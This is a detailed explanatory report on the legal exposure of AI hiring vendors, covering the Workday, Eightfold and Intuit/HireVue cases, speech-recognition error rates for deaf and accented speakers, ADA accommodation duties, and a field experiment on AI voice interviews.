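Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The retailer's argument would no longer fail simply because a recruiter had time to read 400 transcripts, but the retailer would still have to show that it needed the decision in order to hire. The Commission presents the change as a clarification that gives businesses more certainty. More employers could lawfully let software reject applicants first, and a person would look at the interview only if the applicant asked.

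## The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits: when the software vendor is liable

Two pending US lawsuits test whether rejected applicants can hold a software vendor liable under laws much older than AI hiring tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants argue that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants argue that Eightfold gave employers secret reports on them and ignored the rules for credit reports and background checks. Both companies reply that they only supply software to employers, and AWS could make the same argument about Connect Talent. No court has found that either company broke the law.

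### Derek Mobley's allegations

Workday's software collects job applications for thousands of organisations and helps some of them sort the applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer rejected him (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

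Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. The insurer Unum rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, so probably no one read his application. The timing is evidence of automation but not of bias, since an employer might have told the software to reject everyone who lacked a particular licence.

Mobley also argues that software could have inferred his race and approximate age from his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Many of the jobs required personality tests or other assessments, and he alleges that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on them.

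He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. One applicant can hardly investigate 100 companies, and the rejections had Workday in common. Three more named plaintiffs joined later, and the case now includes sex discrimination claims, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

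Mobley originally accused Workday of intentional discrimination too, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim in July 2024 because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. His remaining federal claims are for disparate impact.

An applicant must first identify a specific practice, and complaining that a company hires too few older people is not enough. Mobley identified the use of Workday's algorithms to screen applicants. Workday objected that its tools vary from one employer to the next, but Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component. For Connect Talent, the practice might be the fluency criterion, the follow-up questions or the transcription. Title VII lets an applicant challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

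The applicant must then show that the practice caused a significant disparity. Plausible allegations are enough at the start of a case, but applicants will need statistics to win at trial. Mobley relied on his own rejections, claims of biased training data and research about biased algorithms. He also cited a hiring algorithm that Amazon had abandoned, which he alleged had disadvantaged women. An applicant suing AWS could cite the same episode, though it would be weak evidence about a different product.

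An employer can't excuse a biased step in hiring by balancing the final result. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling in *Connecticut v. Teal* on this point. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the retailer, and 60 men and 40 women advance based on Connect Talent's scores. Even if the recruiter then hires 20 men and 20 women, the women eliminated because of their scores could still sue.

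The defendant then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This could be harder for a vendor than for an employer, because Workday would have to justify its scores for jobs at hundreds of other companies.

The final step is to consider whether there is a less harmful alternative, which for the retailer could be the same interview without the fluency criterion. Age claims don't include this step, and the defence is easier because the defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

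### The 2024 ruling that a vendor can be an agent

The federal laws on discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin had dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't allege enough to bring Workday under these laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley refiled it with more detail, and the EEOC supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

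On 12 July 2024 Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. If Mobley's allegations are true, Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

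Lin contrasted this with a manager who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth, then removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the manager's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers rejections is not an agent either.

Workday argued that vendors don't need to be liable because the law already covers employers. Lin answered with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

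She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. AWS probably wouldn't count as one either, since Connect Talent interviews people who have already applied.

The ruling only allowed Mobley's lawsuit to continue. Lin did not decide how Workday's software works, whether it rejected anyone or whether it is biased.

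### Applicants over 40 join the case

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other people who might have the same age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". People have to opt in to this kind of collective action, whereas most class actions for damages include them automatically unless they opt out.

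Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software doesn't recommend anyone. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that someone with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject people by itself. She left the two sides to work out whether "good" and "fair" results also count.

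People can join the lawsuit without proving that they would have got the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which is enough to ask for a court order changing the software. Their qualifications could matter later if they claim money.

Workday also warned that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she added applicants whom another set of AI tools, HiredScore, had scored or screened. Workday had bought the company that made those tools.

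The standard of proof for this preliminary step was low, and the step only allowed people to be told about the case and join it. By November 2026, more than 15,000 had joined.

### Workday's defence in late 2026

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since asked Lin to certify class actions as well. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings, which are Workday's arguments, not court findings.

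Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that each employer chooses whether to switch on the AI tools and decides whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday was the employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored or screened most of the people who joined the lawsuit.

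Workday's most damaging argument may be about statistics. It says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in the second step of their age claim. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, at least for finding people to notify, and a statistician might be able to use them too. Applicants who sue over Connect Talent could have the same problem, because its dashboard doesn't show anyone's age.

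Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose one application in 50 normally leads to an interview, and the software halves that to one in 100. Someone who applied to 20 employers of each kind would more likely than not get no interviews. Detecting the effect would require comparing success rates across many thousands of applications.

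Workday has also argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, and Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summarises the effect of the March order as "not much, carry on". But if the appeals court for California sided with Workday on this question, the ruling could end the claims of all 15,000 people in the collective.

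In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, including for people outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday can be liable for its own conduct even if the employer isn't liable. AWS has its headquarters in Seattle, so an applicant in Texas would have trouble using the same argument to bring a California claim against it. The retailer's applicants in Los Angeles wouldn't need to rely on the vendor's location, because they are in California themselves.

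Lin is due to hear Workday's two November requests on 9 March 2027. The case is almost four years old, and no court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

### Whether AWS would be an agent

Connect Talent does more of the traditional work of hiring than Candidate Skills Match, because it both conducts and grades the interview. When DeMaio describes the software handing off to a recruiter afterwards, he comes close to describing delegated work.

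AWS's best reply is that the employer approves the criteria. Lin excluded people from the collective if the software had screened them only on criteria that the employer alone had selected. But AWS's agents draft the competencies, so an employer that approves them has not selected the criteria alone. Even if a retailer rewrote every question, the software would still grade the answers. Grading how well someone dealt with an angry customer requires a lot of judgement, unlike using a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, which requires none.

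AWS could also argue that a recruiter makes the final decision and that it doesn't advertise automatic rejections. That would distinguish its case from the 1:50 a.m. rejection email, but under Lin's 2025 order, software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. Sending the recruiter a low score could count as taking part.

Chang proposes that when a person reviews a tool's recommendations, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost always follow them, but not if recruiters treat them as one consideration among several. Under this test, AWS would probably be the agent of a retailer whose recruiter stops after the first 100 names, but not of one whose recruiter reads all 400 transcripts and often disagrees with the scores. Applicants could cite the vendor's marketing about how much time recruiters save to support their case.

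This test is sensible for a single employer, but it makes AWS's legal status depend on how its customers behave, which AWS can't fully control. It also helps Workday argue against a class action, because a court may have to examine employers one at a time if a vendor's legal status depends on how closely each recruiter followed the software. In 2025 Lin avoided this problem by treating the software's effect on older applicants as a question common to everyone, however much weight each employer gave the results. She will now have to decide whether the evidence supports that approach.

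Agency law also requires the employer to have some control over the agent, which is hard to show when the employer can't inspect how the software works. Chang argues that an employer keeps enough control if it can switch off a feature, overrule a result or cancel the contract. Control is easier to show with Connect Talent because the retailer approves the interview plan. But if AWS stresses that control, it strengthens the case that it is the retailer's agent.

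AWS's contract makes the customer responsible for legal compliance, but that wouldn't settle whether AWS is liable, since courts look at what an agent does, not what the contract calls it. Under Lin's reasoning, a court probably wouldn't dismiss a well-drafted complaint against AWS at the start. It is much less certain that AWS would lose at trial, and other judges don't have to follow her. California's regulations already define an agent in similar terms. The retailer would remain liable for its own hiring in any case.

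### The federal government stops bringing these cases

The EEOC no longer holds the position in its 2024 brief. In January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, it removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. In April, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those in Title VII. The order's stated policy, as Chang quotes it, is "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts".

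The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's interpretation of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions was constitutional. In June the office answered with the opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Lucas said it would "provide clarity", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two other nearly 40-year-old guidance documents. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

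Private suits can continue because neither the order nor the opinion can change a statute. Epstein Becker Green points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. The opinion also concerns Title VII, so it doesn't directly affect the age and disability claims against Workday, which rest on other laws. Chang argues that Lin's ruling on agents also stands, because it relies on the word "agent" in the statute rather than on the EEOC's guidance.

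The opinion could still influence judges. The Employer Handbook lists three limits that the Justice Department wants on these claims:

- Applicants would need strong proof that the practice caused the disparity.
- Employers could establish business necessity more easily.
- Applicants would have to identify an alternative that works equally well.

Each limit would make one step of the claim harder for the applicant, and Workday or AWS could ask a court to adopt them.

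Applicants also lose a public agency that could investigate and sue for them. Under Title VII, someone who wins a disparate-impact case can get back pay and a court order, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. A ten-week winter job at $18 an hour and 30 hours a week pays $5,400. A losing defendant may also have to pay the applicant's legal fees, but few lawyers would take on a company like AWS for one such client. Without the EEOC, applicants depend largely on being able to sue as a group, which Lin will consider in March.

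### The credit-report theory against Eightfold

Eightfold's software ranks job candidates for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. On 20 January 2026, applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and similar state laws. Their claims don't require them to prove bias. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC. The case has since moved to federal court, where it is a proposed class action.

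The 1970 Act covers hiring as well as loans. A "consumer report" can be any information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in a hiring decision. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly collects or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others. Background-check companies are the usual example in hiring.

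Eightfold allegedly does the same thing with software. It scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to Epstein Becker Green. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that it also labels some applicants "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. Kistler applied for product-management jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through links containing Eightfold's name. According to HRD's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*, she says she never received a separate disclosure that the company would obtain a report on her, and never authorised one.

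If a score is a consumer report, applicants have rights at three points:

- Before getting the report, the employer must disclose this in a separate document and obtain written permission.
- Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights.
- If the applicant disputes something in the report, the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

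Applicants must receive the copy before they are rejected, whereas Colorado's new law gives employers up to 30 days after a rejection to explain it. An applicant could therefore correct an error in their file, such as the wrong job title, while the job was still open. For wilful violations, each person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, so claims from 400 applicants would total $40,000 to $400,000.

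Eightfold disputes the claims, as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argues that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Eightfold says employers use its software as part of their own HR systems, which gives them a similar role to the one they have in Workday's defence. If the court agrees, employers could avoid the Act by buying software that evaluates applicants instead of buying a report on them.

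### Outside data and interview answers

The two sides also disagree about where Eightfold's information comes from. The complaint alleges that the company gathers data from outside the application, including social media profiles, location data and records of what people do on their devices. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes this as scraping online sources. Applicants can't correct mistakes in profiles they don't know exist, which is the problem Congress had in mind when it regulated credit bureaus.

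AWS says Connect Talent scores applicants' interview answers and their results on any skills assessment. Applicants know what they said, though they may not know how the software transcribed or graded it. AWS doesn't advertise any use of social media or location data.

This gives AWS a defence that Eightfold may not have. The Act exempts reports that contain only the reporting company's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. Some courts have applied the exemption to laboratories that test workers for drugs, because a laboratory reports the result of its own test. AWS could argue that Connect Talent likewise reports on an interview that AWS's software conducted.

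A claimant could reply that an applicant's account of running a returns desk is about work for a former employer, not a transaction with AWS, and that the Act covers companies that evaluate information as well as those that collect it. AWS would still have a stronger defense than Eightfold if the allegations against Eightfold are true.

AWS's position would be weaker if it combined the interview with other data or reused scores. Suppose someone interviews with the retailer in October and with a hotel in November. If AWS gave the hotel the October score, AWS would be acting much more like a credit bureau, and the applicant would have a strong reason to want a copy of the score. AWS's public description doesn't suggest that it shares scores between employers.

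## The complaint against Intuit and HireVue: speech recognition and disability

On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, filed a discrimination complaint for a deaf Pawnee woman identified as D.K. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, had interviewed her through HireVue's video platform and turned her down for promotion. D.K. speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. The ACLU argues that software probably transcribes many of her words incorrectly, and that a system scoring the transcript would then give her a lower score. Connect Talent also transcribes spoken answers, so a deaf applicant could have the same problem with it.

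### D.K.'s application for promotion

D.K. had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and earned a bonus every year, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025). In her last job there, she answered questions from a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager's job, and in June 2024 Intuit invited her to take a HireVue interview.

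She asked for a professional captioner to type the instructions and questions as the recorded interviewer spoke. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. The complaint alleges that no such option appeared, so she had to use Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. The assessment included about a dozen video questions and took her around three hours.

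Intuit rejected her in August. In September, a feedback email advised her to give more concise answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the last comment "deeply offensive". The return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's software generated the feedback. The feedback is weak evidence of how she was scored, since a hearing applicant could easily have received the same advice.

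According to the complaint, Intuit had earlier used other software to check whether staff followed a script on customer calls, and it gave D.K. low marks because it didn't recognise all her words. Intuit allegedly moved her from telephone calls to written chat without changing the software.

### The claims, the denials and the outcome so far

The complaint accuses both companies of violating Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law on disability discrimination. It alleges that D.K. couldn't be sure what the interviewer was asking, and that software then probably misjudged her answers. It treats HireVue as an employment agency and also as Intuit's agent, the theory Mobley uses against Workday.

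HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it accommodates all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the claim about automated scoring largely fails. The ACLU mostly describes what HireVue's AI "can" do. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, from Public Justice, which also represents D.K., is less careful and presents the transcription and analysis as fact. Intuit's records of which features it switched on should settle the question. The captioning claim doesn't depend on the answer, because D.K. needed to understand the interview questions even if a person watched every reply.

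No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. Federal investigations of such complaints are confidential, so this one may have ended without an announcement. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC told its offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by 30 September 2025. D.K.'s federal race claim rests on disparate impact, so the EEOC may have dropped that claim and given her 90 days to sue.

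Her claim about captions is of a different kind, one the EEOC still pursues. In *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*, Romero (2026) reports on the agency's case over an applicant who came to an orientation where no interpreter appeared.

### How a wrong word becomes a lower score

An automated interview of the kind the ACLU describes scores a spoken answer in stages. A speech recogniser converts the recording into text by estimating which words best fit the sounds. A language model interprets the text, and the system rates it against the competencies for the job. The scoring stage has no access to the recording, so it treats a wrong word in the transcript as something the applicant said.

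Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate. They add up the words that the software replaced, left out or inserted, and divide the total by the number of words the person spoke.

In an invented example, an applicant for a shop job says, "I wasn't late once in three years. When a customer was upset, I heard them out and offered an exchange." The transcript reads, "I was late once in three years. When a customer was upset, I hurried them out and offered an exchange." Two of the 20 words are wrong, an error rate of 10 per cent.

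Suppose the real answer would have earned 5 out of 5 for handling complaints, and the altered one earns 1. The software's stated reason is that the applicant hurried upset customers out of the shop. This reason matches the transcript, so a recruiter would have to play the recording to discover the mistake. If the software had left out "a" and "an" instead, the error rate would also have been 10 per cent, but the score would probably have stayed the same.

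*EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that transcripts of deaf people's speech can contain invented phrases and omit function words. Function words are small words such as "not" and "to", and a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

A human reader may not correct for transcription errors. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found in an experiment that people rated both speakers and what they said lower when the subtitles contained errors. Ratings fell by the same amount for speakers with and without a standard American accent, but speakers whose words the software gets wrong more often would be marked down more often. AWS says a recruiter makes the final decision, but that is little help if the recruiter relies on the faulty transcript.

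### Deaf speakers and people who stutter

The complaint cites a finding that software gets every other word wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested systems from AWS, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on 850 recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. These are the average error rates across the four systems:

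| Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---:|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| All deaf or hard of hearing | 52.6% |
| Highly intelligible speech | 9.5% |
| Moderately intelligible speech | 46.6% |
| Less intelligible speech | 85.9% |
| Hearing loss after learning to speak | 37.1% |
| Hearing loss before learning to speak | 80.5% |
| Communicate mainly by speech | 19.7% |
| Use both speech and sign language | 51.5% |
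| Communicate mainly by sign language | 70.2% |

Deafness alone does not reliably predict how well the software will work. Its error rate for the most intelligible deaf speakers was close to its rate for hearing speakers, but its transcripts of the least intelligible would have been almost useless. With only 24 people divided into several groups, the exact percentages are uncertain, though a tenfold difference overall is hard to attribute to chance. Finding the error rate for D.K., who uses both speech and sign language, would take recordings of her own speech, because it can't be worked out from a group average.

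Stuttering also causes errors. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) reports an error rate of 21.5 per cent on stuttered speech for a basic version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Further training reduced the rate to 18.3 per cent.

Even a perfect transcript could hurt someone who stutters. If it reproduces every repeated word and the employer has approved fluency as a criterion, the applicant will lose points for the stutter. If the software removes the repetitions, the scoring model will receive only the answer. An employer should ask which kind of transcript its vendor produces.

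### Accents, dialects and newer speech models

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black American speakers and 19 per cent for white ones. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) notes that the gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases.

Speech recognition has improved greatly since then. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely downloadable models on about 43,000 recordings. About 26,000 of these were of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary couldn't explain the results. All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent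 for white speakers.

The racial gap in error rates has narrowed from 16 percentage points in 2020 to under six in this model, but the ratio has risen from nearly two to one to three to one. The recordings differ too much for a precise comparison. For an interview score, the number of wrong words probably matters more than the ratio. The largest version of Whisper had almost equal error rates for the two groups, at 10.3 and 9.4 per cent, but the less equal model would still get slightly fewer of a Black applicant's words wrong.

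A newer or larger model is not always more accurate for a particular accent. Whisper's largest version had an error rate of 19.0 per cent on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, compared with 13.2 per cent for its medium-sized version. About half of the larger model's errors were words it had inserted, often in repetitive loops. It also transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", which a person might say.

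Poor recording conditions can widen the gap in error rates between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise, the most accurate model's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for Indian accents but did not rise for Canadian ones. Inserting a silence a quarter as long as the recording roughly quadrupled the smallest Whisper model's error rate for African accents. Both results matter for telephone interviews, because applicants may be somewhere noisy and may pause to think.

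Two studies tested Amazon's own speech recogniser, Amazon Transcribe. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured error rates of 7 per cent for white speakers, 9 per cent for Black speakers, 12 per cent for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 13 per cent for Mexican Americans. For every group, Amazon had the lowest error rate of the four companies tested. But each group had only four speakers, who read from a word list, and the software dates from 2022.

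The other study, *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, came from Amazon's own researchers. Liu, McNeney and colleagues compared automatic transcripts of recordings from 467 recently hired staff with human transcripts. The error rate was 11 per cent for American accents, 18 per cent for Indian accents and 21 per cent for Chinese accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) also found large differences by first language, with lower error rates for Hindi speakers than for Chinese and Vietnamese speakers. A vendor's single figure for "accented English" could therefore hide large differences between accents.

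Some newer models process speech without a separate transcript. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found mostly small differences in how well such models responded to different accents, though the differences were larger in some models. AWS appears not to have disclosed which speech model Connect Talent uses, so these error rates don't directly apply to it.

Amazon, Google and OpenAI have launched projects to collect more varied speech, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Koenecke told Axios that more data alone won't solve the problem.

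### Whether transcription errors change hiring scores

The best direct evidence is reassuring about most of the groups it covers. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. A person and four automatic systems transcribed every interview, and the researchers used each kind of transcript to train and test scoring models.

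The commercial speech recognisers were significantly biased in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's first language. But the errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. One likely reason is that people repeat their points in a long answer, so a few wrong words have little effect on the score. A model trained on imperfect transcripts may also learn to ignore common errors.

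Amazon's study supports the same conclusion. Human experts scored staff by listening to them, and a language model scored the automatic transcripts. The two sets of scores correlated fairly well (0.66 to 0.74) and showed similar differences between sexes and between ethnic groups. Liu and colleagues gave the model text instead of sound so that it couldn't directly use accent or pitch. If AWS confirmed that Connect Talent works the same way, it would have a good answer to many critics.

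Neither study compared disabled people with others, and their results can't safely be extended to the deaf speakers in Zhao's sample. A scoring model may still work with one wrong word in ten, but when half the words are wrong, the answer may be too garbled to score. Errors can also cancel out in an average across a thousand interviews and still be serious for an individual, such as the applicant whose transcript left out their work on the returns desk.

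Accurate transcripts don't guarantee fair scores either. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had language models score interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, and the Indian transcripts consistently scored lower. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap may partly reflect what they said, but better speech recognition wouldn't remove it.

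### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires

The ADA's employment rules cover employers with at least 15 employees. Three of its duties are especially relevant to a spoken interview with software:

- An employer must make a reasonable accommodation for a qualified applicant's known disability, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. An accommodation is a change that gives the applicant a fair chance, such as captions or a different format.
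- An employer may not use a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, disabled people unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- An employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the applicant's impaired hearing or speech. The exception is a test meant to measure hearing or speech itself.

Applicants normally have to ask for an accommodation, though they don't need to use legal terms. The employer can choose a different accommodation from the one requested, provided it works. Intuit could lawfully have offered D.K. good subtitles instead of a captioner, but subtitles that she couldn't turn on would not meet its duty to accommodate her.

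The rule on screening out also protects individuals, so a deaf applicant doesn't necessarily need statistics about other applicants. This matters because few employers interview enough deaf people to calculate a meaningful rate. New York's bias audits wouldn't provide one because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity. An employer that defends its test as job-related must also show that no reasonable accommodation would have let the person meet the requirement.

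Having a person make the final decision doesn't satisfy these duties. If an applicant couldn't understand the questions, the employer failed to accommodate them during the interview, regardless of who read the scores afterwards.

Like California law, the ADA bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before a conditional job offer. The ACLU (2026) relied on this rule in an October complaint to California's Civil Rights Department against Criteria Corporation, another maker of hiring tests. One Criteria test asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions, which the ACLU says closely resembles clinical tests for autism.

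### "Listening" and the alternatives to a voice interview

AWS's product page lists listening among the competencies that Connect Talent's assessments can test. Listening could mean hearing speech accurately or paying attention to what someone wants. A shop assistant needs to pay attention, which a deaf assistant can do by lip-reading or by asking a customer to type on a phone. If the hypothetical retailer tested listening with spoken questions alone, a deaf applicant's score might mostly reflect their hearing.

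The retailer could reply that it meant to test hearing, but it would then have to show that the job requires hearing, which would be very difficult for a job stacking shelves. A call centre would have a stronger case, though a captioned telephone might be a reasonable accommodation there.

AWS describes only spoken interviews in its FAQs. The FAQs and product page don't mention captions, typed answers, sign-language interpreters or an interview with a person, or explain how an applicant could request them. AWS's *Accessibility compliance* covers Amazon Connect in general and describes support for screen readers, which help blind people use a website but don't help deaf people understand spoken questions. AWS may offer more to its preview customers privately.

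Alternatives are possible. Bullhorn, which sells a competing AI screening tool, publishes instructions, *Adding Opt-Out and Accommodation Paths to Your Screener Workflow*, for adding a text-based or human-led version. It recommends these for applicants who need an accommodation and for those who don't want AI to screen them.

The retailer's invitation should name someone who can arrange an alternative. D.K. knew whom to ask only because she already worked at Intuit. Her invitation gave an address for technical support but didn't mention accommodations. The retailer could hardly claim that holding a few interviews separately was an undue hardship when the software had conducted all the others.

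No single alternative suits everyone. Typing avoids transcription errors, but written English is a second language for some people who grew up signing. An interpreter may suit them better, although D.K. didn't ask for one because Intuit's interpreters had struggled with tax terms.

Some applicants won't ask for anything because they won't know that the software got their words wrong. Others have a foreign accent, which is not a disability under the ADA, so they would have to rely on the rules against discrimination by race or national origin. The retailer can look for these errors itself by comparing some low-scoring applicants' recordings with the transcripts. Listening to 20 recordings of 15 minutes each would take five hours.

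## A field experiment on AI voice interviews and what it shows

In 2025 two economists compared AI job interviews with interviews by human recruiters, using people who had applied for real jobs. Applicants interviewed by AI were slightly more likely to get an offer. Recruiters judged every interview, so the results are evidence about AI interviewing but not about AI scoring, which Connect Talent also does.

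### How the experiment worked

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between 7 March and 7 June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

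Recruiters and software followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, about as long as one with Connect Talent. The software disclosed at the start that it was an AI and that a recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the decision.

In all three groups, applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and reasoning, and a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results. The recruiter rated the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer.

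| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received a job offer | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Started the job | 6.6% | 5.6% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Still employed after a month | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers than human interviews did, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. These are increases of 12, 18 and 17 per cent. Differences this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

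In a survey, 48 per cent of the firm's recruiters wrongly predicted that people hired after AI interviews would be less likely to stay, and only 13 per cent predicted that they would be more likely to.

About 82 per cent of the people who started work were still there after a month, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The AI group had more people in work after a month because more of them started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6 per cent retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started the job, but the figure in the experiment's paper covers everyone who accepted, including those who never turned up.

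The latest version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports the same 12 per cent increase in offers and adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

### Why the AI group got more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the software collected more useful information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters. It covered ten or more topics in half its interviews, twice the recruiters' share. Applicants also exchanged more turns with the software and used a richer vocabulary, both of which predicted offers when recruiters conducted the interviews.

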